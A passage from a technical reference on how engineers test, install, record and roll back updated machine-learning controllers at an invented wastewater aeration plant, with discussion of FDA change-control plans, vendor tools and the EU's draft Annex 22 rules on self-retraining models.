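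Extending the stage is an inefficient way to test rare conditions. If the aeration plant has five storm days a year, spread evenly, a two-week period has only about an 18% chance of including one. Ending the stage after a set number of disturbances, such as three heavy load peaks, may work better than ending it on a fixed date. Sha and colleagues note that reasonable controllers often agree when the process is far from its setpoint, because they all push hard to bring it back. Disagreement during a load peak is therefore a stronger warning than disagreement when the load is steady, and could reveal a fault like that of the unstable temperature controller, which would push the wrong way.

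In **advisory operation**, the process responds to the new version, and an operator can refuse a strange target. This is most useful when engineers need the operators' judgement, for example on whether to run closer to the ammonia limit. But the results depend on the operators as well as the controller, because recommendations they reject never affect the plant. Operators in Tucson often rejected them. Operators are also unlikely to catch a small, lasting error, because a target of 1.4 looks no stranger than one of 1.6.

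**A closed-loop trial with narrower limits.** During a trial of fixed length, the old version can run in shadow mode while software keeps the new version's output within a set margin of the old one's. In the temperature example, a margin of 0.5 means that the temperature can settle at most

0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 degrees

from its target, whatever the new controller computes. This holds even for the unstable controller. Fixed limits of −1 and 1 would let that controller push the temperature 20 degrees away, so a margin around the old version's output can be much safer than fixed limits. It works only while the old version still suits the plant.

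The trial has to last long enough for errors to appear. Without a margin, the faulty temperature controller is 5.9 degrees off after four steps and 8.9 after ten. At the aeration plant, an eight-hour shift is only about twice the four-hour delay between oxygen and ammonia, so two weeks is more sensible, and effects on how the sludge settles might take longer. Engineers should also count how often the software limited the new version's target. If the target was at the edge of the margin most of the time, the trial mainly tested the margin rather than the new version. They can widen the margin in steps as evidence accumulates.

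A plant with four parallel basins could install the new version on one of them first. All four would face the same weather, and a bad version would affect only a quarter of the flow. If ammonia in that basin's outflow rose by 4 milligrams per litre, ammonia in the combined outflow would rise by 1. No two basins behave identically, so engineers should swap the versions between basins halfway through the trial. If the basins share blowers, a new version that uses more air may leave less for the other basins and make the old version look worse than it is.

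The invented plant has only one basin, but it could alternate the two versions, as Google's team alternated its controllers from day to day. The condition of the sludge carries over from one day to the next, so each version should probably run for at least a week at a time. A vendor with many customers could try the update at one plant first, although success there is weaker evidence for a plant with different equipment.

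### Agreeing changes in advance: the FDA's plans

A plant could partly copy a system used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker can then update the device without a new application for each change the plan covers.

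FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 edition keeps them. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining on new data of the same type and range. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined.

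In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows a retrained version to go into use if it raises fewer false alarms and the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original device's. In another scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan did not include tests for it. By the same logic, a retrained aeration controller that turned out to handle maintenance shutdowns well should not gain authority over them without separate tests.

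The aeration plant could write a plan for its yearly retraining. It would fix the six inputs, the reward and the limits, name the 200 test scenarios, and specify a week of shadowing and a two-week trial. Two of the FDA's rules would be especially useful:

- The maker compares each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise small losses can add up. If every version may pass two fewer scenarios than the last, five updates can reduce the total from 196 to 186 without any of them failing.
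- If a version fails its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This discourages engineers from rerunning a test until the version passes.

Update plans of this kind are already used for medical devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The retrained version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse than its predecessor in subgroups of patients. For a plant, operating conditions such as storms and cold nights could take the place of these subgroups. However, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

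Several features would not transfer to a plant, most importantly that an outside body approves the plan and can enforce it. The FDA can seize a device if its maker departs from the plan. But process-safety rules generally leave the content of a review to the plant, so the managers who wrote a plan could also relax it when it became inconvenient.

Medical test data are also easier to reuse. Diagnostic software doesn't change the X-ray it reads, and doctors can often establish the correct diagnosis. A controller's actions affect the plant data recorded afterward, and engineers can seldom establish what the correct action would have been. Passing a test on stored data is therefore weaker evidence for a controller than for diagnostic software.

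Most of the FDA's examples also have a person between the software and the patient. The ventilator software recommends settings that a healthcare provider then enters, which is advisory mode. The ultrasound software adjusts the imaging system automatically, but none of the six examples controls a treatment directly. A plant that copied such a plan for a closed-loop controller would have to add its own live trial.

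Finally, a plan covers only changes that its author can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* considers this a serious limitation for innovative AI. The aeration plant's operators can plan for yearly retraining, but probably not for an unexpected blower failure and a replacement that behaves differently. European law has a similar exception for planned changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

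### The four aeration updates

The table applies this reasoning to the four changes at the invented plant. The table is this reference's synthesis, not a published standard, and its numbers are illustrative. Each path assumes the plant has completed any management-of-change review its procedures require.

| Change | Path to full authority | Reason | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with another year of data | Regression tests, one week in shadow mode, then two weeks in closed loop within 0.2 of the old version's target | The inputs, objective and plant are the same, but the new weights may respond differently | Ammonia reaches 80% of its limit, or the target is at the edge of the margin for most of a day. Return to the old version |
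| Heavier energy penalty | Management accepts the added ammonia risk. Regression tests, one week in advisory mode, then four weeks in closed loop with no target below 1.2 | The change is meant to alter behaviour, so people have to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable | Night-time ammonia peaks exceed a level agreed beforehand. Return to the old version |
| New ammonia sensor | Keep the old sensor in control. Run a copy of the same version on the new sensor in shadow mode for two weeks, then switch sensors | The weights are the same, but one input may have a different meaning or delay | The two copies' targets differ by more than 0.1 for over an hour. Keep the old sensor, or use the fixed oxygen target if it has failed |
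| New blower | Fixed oxygen target while engineers test the blower and refit the simulator. Regression tests of the existing version, a few days in advisory mode, then two weeks in closed loop between 1.6 and 2.2 | The version is the same, but the evidence for it came from a different plant | Oxygen does not follow its target, or ammonia reaches 80% of its limit. Return to the fixed target |

Shadow mode is most informative for the new sensor because it directly compares the two sets of readings and their effect on the target. This matters because the controller cannot correct a sensor error it cannot detect. In the temperature example, a sensor that reads 4 degrees low makes the old controller's correction 0.6 too high, and the tank settles 3 degrees above its target.

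Shadow mode adds almost nothing for the new blower, since the controller version has not changed. Returning to an earlier version would not help much either, because none has run with this blower. The fixed target is safer, provided engineers have checked that the oxygen loop works with the new equipment.

The trial of the heavier energy penalty cannot measure the risk that management accepted. At the earlier estimate of 0.01 steps over the ammonia limit per quiet night, 28 quiet nights would total only 0.28 steps, so the trial would probably end without a breach even if the estimate were several times too low. The stopping condition therefore uses ammonia peaks, which the engineers can compare every night.

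A full return to shadow and then advisory operation makes sense when an update invalidates most of the original evidence. Examples include a new type of network with different inputs, control over equipment the old version did not control, and a move to a process where damage develops slowly and no reliable fallback exists. It may also make sense when the operators have changed and few remember running the plant without the controller.

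Engineers should preferably make these changes separately. If they install the blower, retrain the controller and raise the energy penalty in the same week, they will not know which change to reverse when ammonia rises. If they do make several changes at once, they should follow the strictest path among them.

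## How are controller versions recorded, installed and rolled back?

If the trial of a retrained controller goes badly, engineers can roll back by putting an earlier version in control again. This is quick if they saved everything the earlier version needs to run. Whether it helps depends on how much the plant has changed since that version was last in control.

### What to save

The network in the invented aeration controller has six inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output. Its 4,673 weights take up about 19 kilobytes, and three years of readings and targets at 15-minute intervals add about 6 megabytes. The plant therefore has room to keep every version, but it is harder to keep track of what belongs with the weights.

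| Item | At the aeration plant | Engineers need it to |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and network design | 4,673 numbers and the layout of the layers | run the version |
| Input scaling | Outlet ammonia divided by 10 before it enters the network | run the version |
| Sensor-tag mapping | Which named signal feeds each input, with its range and units | run the version |
| Limits | Targets between 0.8 and 2.5, fallback target of 2.0 | run the version |
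| Runtime software | Software libraries, the 15-minute cycle, the rule for missing readings | run the version |
| Reward and hyperparameters | w_E, w_N, the discount factor, the learning rate | repeat or explain the training |
| Training data and simulator version | The plant records, and the simulator fitted to them | repeat or explain the training |
| Training code and random seed | The exact program and its starting number | repeat or explain the training |
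| Approval record | Test results, the management-of-change review, the approver's name, the sensors and blowers then installed | judge whether the version still suits the plant |

Saving the training code, data and seed does not replace saving the weights, because retraining may produce a different network. A different processor or library may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow during training.

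At a European plant, the approval record should also explain whether the controller counts as a safety component under the EU AI Act. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that an amending law adopted in July 2026 narrowed the term. A system that only optimises or automates a process no longer counts unless its failure endangers health and safety. Whether a controller that moves valves counts therefore depends on the site's own risk analysis. The duties for high-risk systems now start on the later dates the Commission had proposed.

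According to *AI Suite on Industrial Edge*, Siemens' development kit packs a model into one file with its surrounding logic, data interfaces and runtime requirements. A separate program updates the firmware and configuration of the device that runs the file. Reinstalling an older file may therefore leave newer firmware in place, so the version record should list both the file and firmware versions.

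Engineers should archive the full file. Siemens also offers "delta packages", which hold only the differences between two versions and are useless without the original. They don't record deletions, so the device copies deleted files over from the original. If engineers removed a faulty conversion table from the new version, a delta package would put it back on the device, though the new software might never read it.

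### Why the old weights may not be enough

Suppose version 7 of the aeration plant's controller ran with the old ammonia probe, which measured from 0 to 10 milligrams per litre. The new analyser measures from 0 to 20. Both send their reading as a percentage of their range. The software converts the percentage to milligrams per litre, then divides by a fixed number to get the network's input. Version 7 divides by 10, and version 8, which the engineers retrained for the new analyser, divides by 20.

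Version 8 then performs badly, and the engineers want version 7 back. The outlet ammonia is 4 milligrams per litre, so the new analyser sends 20%.

| What the engineers restore | Converted reading | Network input | Ammonia level that this input meant in version 7's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weights of version 7 | 20% of 20 = 4 | 4 / 20 = 0.2 | 2 |
| All of version 7 | 20% of 10 = 2 | 2 / 10 = 0.2 | 2 |
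| Version 7 with the new analyser's range | 20% of 20 = 4 | 4 / 10 = 0.4 | 4 |

Restoring only the weights makes the network read ammonia at half its actual level. It might then set an oxygen target of 1.3 instead of 2.1, and no alarm would sound because both values are within the limits. Restoring the complete old version causes the same error because its record describes a probe that is no longer installed.

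Restoring all of version 7 could also stop the plant from switching to its fixed oxygen target when ammonia nears its limit. If the limit is 5 milligrams per litre, the plant should switch at 80% of that, or 4, which the true level has already reached. But if the monitoring software uses the controller's converted reading, it receives a 2 and does nothing. The monitor should have its own conversion, which engineers change when they change the sensor but not when they change the controller.

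Only the combination in the last row gives the network a correctly scaled reading. It has never run before, so it is a new version by the definition used here. The engineers should build and test it on the day they replace the probe. Otherwise, somebody may have to work out the scaling during the night while ammonia is rising. Even with this combination, the analyser's readings arrive with a delay that was absent from version 7's training.

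### Installing a new version

Suppose version 8 turned out well after all, and a year later the engineers install its retrained successor, version 9. They first check that the file's hash matches the one in the approval record. They then check its digital signature to confirm that it came from someone who holds the vendor's or plant's signing key. These checks only rule out a wrong or altered file, because a badly trained network can also have a valid signature.

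The new version must also fit the program that calls it. TwinCAT, control software from the German automation company Beckhoff, can run neural networks stored in ONNX, a common file format. Beckhoff's *Preparing ONNX for use with TwinCAT Machine Learning Server* explains that the software derives hashes from the shape and order of a model's inputs and outputs, so two models that match in both can use the same data types. The software also verifies a signature on those types. These checks should catch a network with a seventh input but not the ammonia error, because the network receives six numbers in the right order whether the software divides one of them by 10 or by 20.

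Ideally, the engineers then load version 9 beside version 8 and run it in shadow mode, but not every setup allows this. Beckhoff's *Workflow* lists exchanging a model at runtime as a standard step. However, according to Beckhoff's *Updating the AI model*, the part of the program that calls the model cannot request outputs from when the old model is unloaded until the new one is ready. A gap of a few seconds hardly matters to a controller that acts every 15 minutes, but if a controller moves a valve every second, the base layer needs to hold the valve during the gap. A second copy of the calling code might avoid the gap.

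If the new model has different inputs or outputs, Beckhoff recommends revising the control program and retesting it. Loading the revised program requires stopping TwinCAT, and going back to the old model presumably requires stopping it again. An engineer who adds a seventh reading to the aeration controller should not count on a quick rollback, so they may want to schedule the change for a planned shutdown.

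Next, the engineers run 1,000 stored sets of readings through the installed copy and compare its targets with the ones the same version produced on the test computer. The two sets of targets should agree to within about 0.001 milligrams per litre. A larger difference points to an installation fault, such as the wrong scaling or a different library. This test cannot detect a live signal connected to the wrong input, so the engineers also compare the six live inputs with the values on the operators' screens.

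Some controllers also have internal memory, which must be correct before they take over. In the predictive controllers that Liu and Sharma describe, the forecast includes the effects of moves the controller has already made. Suppose such a controller runs the invented hexane column, where an extra tonne of steam per hour eventually raises the temperature by 2 °C. The old version makes that increase, and when the temperature has risen by 0.5 °C, the engineers switch to a new version with an empty memory.

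The old version forecast the 1.5 °C rise still to come. The new version forecasts no change from the current temperature, so it adds another 0.75 tonnes to make up the missing 1.5 °C. Unless it corrects this in time, the column ends up 1.5 °C too hot. The usual correction, which adjusts the forecast to match each measurement, removes the error so far but does not add the remaining rise. The engineers should therefore copy the recent moves into the new version or wait until the column has settled. Settling can take many hours, so they would need to copy more than the last few minutes of moves.

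The aeration network has no such memory, since it calculates each target from the current six readings. The software around it may still store data, such as the last valid reading from a failed sensor. That software should also start from the present target. If version 8 last wrote 1.7 and version 9 calculates 1.4, the software can lower the target in three steps of 0.1 to avoid a sudden change at the blowers.

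At the switchover, permission to write passes from one version to the other in a single step, so the two never write at the same time. A weekday morning is a good time to switch. Because of the four-hour delay between oxygen and ammonia, the effects of a switch at 3 p.m. on a Friday would appear at 7 p.m., after the engineers have gone home.

The watch period that follows is the limited closed-loop trial, with version 8 still loaded and running in shadow mode. At the end of the two weeks, a named person compares the results with criteria agreed beforehand and either accepts version 9 or reverses the change. If nobody has signed by then, the software should return control to version 8, provided that version 8 still suits the plant, so that a forgotten trial doesn't become permanent.

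### What should trigger a rollback, and who may start it?

A useful trigger has a measurement, a threshold, a duration and an action. "Poor performance" has none of these, so night-shift staff will disagree about whether it has occurred. The aeration plant might use the following triggers.

| Trigger | Action | Who may start it |
|---|---|---|
| No valid target for two cycles in a row (30 minutes) | Fixed oxygen target | Software |
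| Outlet ammonia at 80% of its limit | Fixed oxygen target now, old version once ammonia has recovered | Software or any operator for the fixed target, a control engineer for the old version |
| Target at the edge of its permitted margin for most of a day | Old version | A control engineer, with the shift supervisor's agreement |
| Oxygen target moves twice as much per day as under the old version, two days running | Old version | A control engineer, with the shift supervisor's agreement |
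| An operator does not trust what the controller is doing | Fixed oxygen target | Any operator |

Taking authority away from the controller should be easier than giving it back. An operator who needs a manager's approval to stop it will probably wait too long, while stopping it by mistake wastes some power for a few hours. Installing another version deserves more thought, because that version could also have faults. The vendor can advise, but should not be the only party able to reverse an update, since its staff may be asleep or the connection may be down.

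Thresholds also have to take into account how often the old version would have reached them. Suppose outlet ammonia reached 80% of its limit on one day in ten under version 8. If the days are independent, the chance that an equally good version 9 reaches it at least once in a two-week trial is

1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77

The fixed target is still the right response each time because it protects the river. But a plant that permanently rejected a version after one such day would discard most of its good updates, so the engineers should first look at what version 8 did on similar days.

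Software could also choose between versions automatically. In *Effective ML Model Versioning in Edge Networks*, Gentzen, Bensalem and Jukan (2024) simulated a program that did this for five models running on a network of four small computers. The program used reinforcement learning to decide whether to switch to the newest version or keep the existing one, with rewards for fast responses, accuracy, security and reliability. Under moderate load, responses were faster than with a policy of always updating. However, every new version in the simulation was an improvement, with each major release raising accuracy and security by about 2%. The program was never tested on a bad version, so the result does not support letting software choose a plant's controller.

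### When rollback does not help

Restoring an old controller leaves the plant in whatever state the new one created. In the earlier temperature example, the faulty controller left a tank 10 degrees too hot. The old controller removes 20% of the remaining deviation at each step, so it takes 11 steps to bring the tank within 1 degree of the target.

That is the favourable case, because the old controller in the example was a simple formula that works at any temperature. In normal service, with the tank within 0.2 degrees of its target, its correction never exceeded 0.03. At 10 degrees from target, the correction is 1.5, fifty times as large. A neural network trained mostly on small deviations might respond unpredictably that far from target. So if the process is already upset, operators should first bring it back with base-layer control and only then consider the old version. At the aeration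 plant, that means holding the fixed oxygen target until ammonia has stayed well below its limit for at least four hours.

The old version may also have become worse since it last ran. Suppose the engineers retrained the aeration controller because version 8 had begun to perform poorly in cold water and had exceeded the ammonia limit on 6 of its last 60 days. Version 9 then exceeds it on 3 of its first 14. That is about twice the rate, but it is weak evidence that version 9 is worse, because a controller with version 8's rate would do as badly or worse over 14 days about 16% of the time. Rolling back would also return the plant to a controller that was already failing. The fixed target is probably the better choice while the engineers investigate, especially if the plant has a record of how well it works in winter. It is probably also the better choice when the trouble is with a new blower,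 because no earlier version has controlled that blower.

Siemens' *AI Inference Server* can run models built for either an older or a newer release of the programming language Python, which makes it easier to keep an old controller usable. But old software can also be a risk because it may no longer receive security fixes. Before restoring an old version, the plant should check whether its software has a weakness that someone has since learned to exploit.

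Engineers can find many of these problems by practising a rollback. Once a year, perhaps during maintenance, they could restore the previous version on a test computer, run the 1,000 stored sets of readings through it and time the whole procedure. They might find that a rollback documented as quick takes six hours because nobody can find the signing key.

### What the products offer

Siemens lists rollback and staged rollout (installing a version on a few devices before the rest) among the functions of its AI Asset Manager. The program also collects measurements from running models and can raise alarms under user-set rules. The company's main example is cameras that inspect circuit boards, where updating fifty stations by hand would take fifty separate operations. Restoring an inspection model is easier than restoring a controller. A bad inspection model may pass faulty boards, but its replacement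 starts afresh with the next picture, whereas a replacement controller has to take over the process in the state its predecessor left it. To use the program for controllers, a plant would have to add its own handling of memory, setpoints and base-layer control.

AspenTech's *Aspen DMC3 Builder* describes a single platform for building and deploying predictive controllers, with an AI-assisted tool for creating the models. This marketing description is too general to help with a rollback plan. A buyer should ask AspenTech for the manual and check whether restoring a controller also restores its tuning, limits and record of recent moves.

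Yokogawa's CENTUM is a distributed control system, the hardware and software that run a plant's control loops and operator screens. Yokogawa began selling version R7.02, which includes AI functions as standard, on 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Le Fil IA reports that the company has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Learned controllers could become much more common if even a small share of those plants upgrade and use the AI functions.

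In R7.02, an "AI control block" calculates outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator. Operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop, and the plant evaluates the model itself before putting it into service. The block runs in the field control station, on the same hardware as the conventional loops. Yokogawa previously sold the algorithm as a service for a separate controller, the e-RT3 Plus. Moving it into the station saves an integration project, but makes it more important to know whether engineers can replace the model without interrupting the loops that are supposed to keep the plant safe in the meantime. Le Fil IA does not cover this, or how the system stores and restores earlier models. Buyers should settle both points with Yokogawa before they need to replace a model.

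R7.02 also includes AI Estimation, which runs on a separate station and estimates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. If a learned controller uses such an estimate as an input, the controller's record should include the estimator's version. Otherwise, updating the estimator would be like replacing the ammonia sensor without recording the change.

Plants with several learned controllers also have to match the controllers' versions. Le Fil IA reports that several coordinated Yokogawa controllers run an acid gas removal unit for Saudi Aramco at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. If engineers retrain such controllers together, they should also roll them back together, because an old version of one running alongside new versions of the others would be an untested combination.

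### When the vendor holds the model

A vendor may train and store a model on its own computers even though the model runs at the plant. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an arrangement with Siemens in which developers keep their models in a cloud registry, a Siemens program at the factory fetches them, and shop-floor devices run them. Whoever controls the factory program decides what the plant installs. That can be the plant's own staff, but Siemens also advertises automatic download and deployment from the cloud. Automatically downloading a new version of a closed-loop controller is fine, as long as somebody at the plant has to activate it.

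The plant has less control if the model runs on the vendor's computers and the plant receives only setpoints. The plant cannot hash the model file and may not notice when the model changes. The contract should require the vendor to send a version number with every setpoint, give notice of each update, let the plant refuse it, and keep the previous version available for an agreed period. The plant should also send the model the same test readings each day and compare its outputs with earlier ones, which can reveal unannounced changes.

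Ahmed and colleagues chose local computers for their steel furnace because they thought security and delay made standard cloud services hard to adopt there. Delay would hardly matter for an aeration controller that acts every 15 minutes, but security would, and so would the vendor's survival. If the vendor closes or withdraws the product, a plant that holds the complete version can keep running it while looking for a replacement, but a plant that only receives setpoints has to go back to its fixed oxygen target.

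## What if the controller retrains itself while in control?

An engineer normally decides when a new version of the controller replaces the old one, but software can also make that decision. It collects new data from the plant, retrains the model and puts the new version in control. Google's cooling controllers, which the team retrained every day, came close to this.

### How often a new version appears

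*Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) calls such arrangements dynamic systems. The article, from the magazine of the pharmaceutical engineering association ISPE, covers systems used under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. It distinguishes four kinds of automatic updating, which would produce very different numbers of controller versions at the invented aeration plant.

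| What starts an update | At the aeration plant | Versions a year |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Every Sunday night | 52 |
| Enough new data has arrived | After every 2,000 usable sets of readings | At most 17 |
| Performance crosses a threshold | When the simulator's ammonia forecasts become too inaccurate | None, or dozens |
| Any new data point | Every 15 minutes | 35,040 |

Retraining on a schedule and retraining after a set amount of new data behave alike while data arrive steadily. They differ when the software discards many readings, for example during a stormy month. Scheduled retraining then uses whatever readings are left, while retraining by data volume is delayed until enough have accumulated.

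A performance threshold avoids pointless updates, but it starts retraining just when something has gone wrong, and the cause may be a broken sensor.

A controller that updates with every data point leaves almost no time to test each update. Müller and colleagues recommend saving interim versions of such a model, but warn that it may be impossible to trace its behaviour at a given moment to one version. An investigator who wants to know why the oxygen target fell at 02:15 may have no copy of the network that set it.

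### Approving the procedure instead of the version

Revalidating a retrained aeration controller by the path suggested earlier takes three weeks. In that time, software that retrains every week will produce three newer versions, and software that updates with every reading will produce 2,016. People therefore have to approve the procedure that produces the versions rather than each version. Müller and colleagues propose a "controlled space", meaning numerical limits and rules within which the model may change.

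At the aeration plant, the approved procedure might run as follows:

1. The software checks the week's data and stops if more than 5% of the readings are missing or outside the sensors' ranges.
2. It refits the simulator and retrains the controller with the same inputs, reward and settings as before.
3. It runs the 200 test scenarios and proves the ten required properties.
4. If the new version passes, it takes over, but only within 0.2 milligrams per litre of the target that an engineer-approved version would set.
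5. If it fails, the present version stays. After three failures in a row, retraining stops until an engineer has found the cause.

The software also has to record which version made each decision. Adding a seventh input or increasing the energy penalty falls outside the procedure and needs an ordinary review. At a plant under OSHA's rule, the procedure itself would need to go through management of change, though OSHA does not appear to have settled whether one review can cover every later version.

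Engineers can test a retraining procedure by running it on stored records. Stepping through three years of records a week at a time produces 156 versions of the controller. If none is bad, the 3/T rule, with T as the number of versions, gives a 95% upper limit of 3/156, or about 1.9%, on the share of bad versions. At 52 updates a year, that limit still allows an average of one bad version a year. The evidence is weaker than 156 independent tests would give, because successive versions share most of their training data.

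The engineers should also test the retraining procedure with bad data. They could freeze the ammonia signal for a week or change its units, then check whether the software blocks the retrained controller from being installed.

Finally, the procedure needs a way to stop the learning. When a model leaves its specification, Müller and colleagues suggest switching to a stable, non-learning model until somebody restarts the learning. The aeration plant could switch to the last version its engineers approved, or to its fixed oxygen target if the equipment has changed.

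### Detecting a change and restraining the response

Retraining on a performance threshold requires telling a real change from noise. A common method, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses until they amount to something:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the day's measurement, k is a level slightly above normal, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose x is the average error of the simulator's ammonia forecasts, normally 0.30 milligrams per litre, with k = 0.35 and h = 0.5. If a worn blower raises the error to 0.45, S grows by 0.10 a day and the alarm sounds on the sixth day. A single day at 0.60 adds only 0.25, and S soon falls back to zero if the error returns to normal. But if the error slowly rises to 0.34 and stays there, S keeps falling back to zero and the alarm may never sound.

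The alarm does not reveal the cause, so a technician should check the sensors before the software learns from them.

Once retraining starts, engineers can restrain it by penalising any departure from the old policy. Suppose the refitted simulator favours an oxygen target of 1.2 on quiet nights, the old version uses 1.5, and training minimises

100(o − 1.2)² + 200(o − 1.5)²

The first term is the loss in the simulator and the second is the restraint. The minimum is at o = 1.4, so the new version moves a third of the way to 1.2. If the software keeps retraining and measures the restraint from the latest version each time, the target falls to 1.33, then to 1.29, and is practically 1.2 after ten rounds. The restraint slows the change, which is useful if somebody is watching, but the controller still ends up at 1.2 even if that value was a simulator error. A restraint measured from one fixed version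 would have held the target at 1.4.

In a 2024 article in *Control Engineering Practice*, Vantilborgh and colleagues detected a change in a machine and then updated its reinforcement-learning controller, limiting how much the update could alter the policy.

Another design never gives the learned part full control. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* adds a limited learned correction to the output of a conventional controller. If the aeration plant's conventional rule gave 1.6 and the correction could not exceed 0.2, the combined output could not fall below 1.4, however many times the learned part had retrained. This design requires a conventional rule that already works reasonably well.

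### Experiments and early industrial use

The main argument for letting a controller learn in service is that equipment wears. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, gives the example of a robot arm that repeats one task. The task looks constant, but the joints wear and accuracy drifts. The paper also counts automatic retraining as continual learning when the system itself triggers it, so the disagreement with engineers who prefer scheduled releases is partly about whether the system or a person starts the retraining.

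A controller may also need to retrain while in control because its simulator never matched the plant. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a controller on the live process, using the current reading and the previous reading, action and reward. However, its case study used a model of a stirred reactor, without the faulty sensors and impatient operators of a real plant.

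*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) reports measurements from real equipment, where the learned part adjusted the two gains of a conventional force controller. On three of four test signals, a version trained on the actuator had tracking errors 12% to 14% lower than one trained only in simulation. On the fourth, which varied at 0.5 hertz, the two were close (5.5 and 5.3 newtons), and a controller with fixed gains beat both with 3.3. Training on the machine can help, but an average over the four signals would not show that the fixed-gain controller was best on one of them. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026) also applied safe reinforcement learning to physical equipment, for calibration, in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*. Calibrating a machine is easier than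 unattended updating at a plant, because it is a bounded job that engineers can supervise.

Müller and colleagues describe a production line that moulds plastic syringes around the clock. The moulds wear, and the raw material varies between batches and suppliers. Their software learns from hundreds of machine signals and recommends new machine settings within ranges the company has already validated. Depending on the mode, a person accepts or rejects each recommendation, or the software writes it straight to the machine.

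The team introduced the system in stages. In the first, it ran alongside the manual process and experts could ignore it. In the second, a responsible person decided on each recommendation. In the third, the software compares each retrained model with past ones, and the new model becomes a candidate for live use only if the line is within specification and a quality measure has improved. Charts show staff which inputs gained or lost importance between two versions. The team had not yet reached fully closed-loop retraining.

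Output rose by 5%, and its variation between shifts fell by 30%. The line had run without optimisation software before, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from retraining, and a frozen model might have achieved most of it. Müller and colleagues also do not report how many retrained models the software rejected, which would be the best evidence that its checks work.

The German organisation appliedAI describes its own project in *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025). The controller is trained by reinforcement learning against a neural network that models the plant. The developers update this model at regular intervals so that the controller can learn new strategies. appliedAI reports a 60% lower control error and a drop in manual control from 20 days to less than one, but does not name the plant or the period, or explain how anyone checks an updated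 model.

Operators can also change the reward in ProcessRLC while it is running. Each change creates a new version, as this report uses the term, even though the model isn't retrained. An approved procedure would therefore have to limit the rewards operators may choose as well as the data the model learns from.

### Should critical uses have frozen models?

European medicines regulators have proposed a much stricter answer. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international inspectors' scheme, released a draft of *Annex 22* for consultation. It covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft allows only static models, whose parameters are fixed, in these critical uses. Models that keep learning in service "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

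People can still change a static model, provided they control the change. Under the draft, a company must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, evaluate whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify a decision not to retest. A drug maker that replaced a blower would have to consider retesting the model even if it hadn't changed the model itself.

The draft's rules on test data would also be awkward for automatic retraining. Developers must keep test data out of training and record how often they use it. Software that retrains every week on all available data can easily train on its own test data, and even if it does not, it is tested on the same data 52 times a year.

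Annex 22 is not final. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. By June, it expected to publish in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the text as a consultation draft.

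Industry mostly objected to the ban. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* criticises it as a binary classification that is inconsistent with the draft's own risk-based approach, and asks that dynamic models be allowed in critical uses where a risk assessment justifies them. The Finnish consortium LifeFactFuture, in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, also opposes blanket bans and wants regulators to judge each case.

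The regulators may soften their position. Brendan Cuddy of EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would consider basing the rules on a model's impact on the product instead of on its type. EMA's announcement of an expert workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions that include how companies could validate adaptive models and how guardrails can stay effective after retraining. Martin Heitmann, a co-author of the syringe article, led the session on validation, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

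Fixed limits on the oxygen target do not depend on the controller's version, but an alarm tuned to the old version's behavior might not go off when a new version fails in a different way.

Müller and colleagues argue that ruling out dynamic models can itself add risk, because a static model fits the process less well over time. This is true if nobody replaces the model, but the draft lets people retrain a static model and release it after testing. The ban slows updates, which matters only when the process changes faster than the company's staff can release new versions. A plant whose raw material changes with every batch might need a model that updates overnight, but a plant whose moulds wear over five years does not.

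They argue that the ban does not cover the syringe software because the line still inspects every syringe, so the software has no direct impact on product quality. That seems reasonable for defects the inspection can detect. A wastewater plant has no equivalent safeguard, since it cannot hold back and discard an hour of bad water. Annex 22 does not apply to wastewater plants, and the EU's machinery rules on self-evolving safety components do not apply to the aeration controller, but the case for frozen versions is at least as strong there.

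### Twenty small steps down

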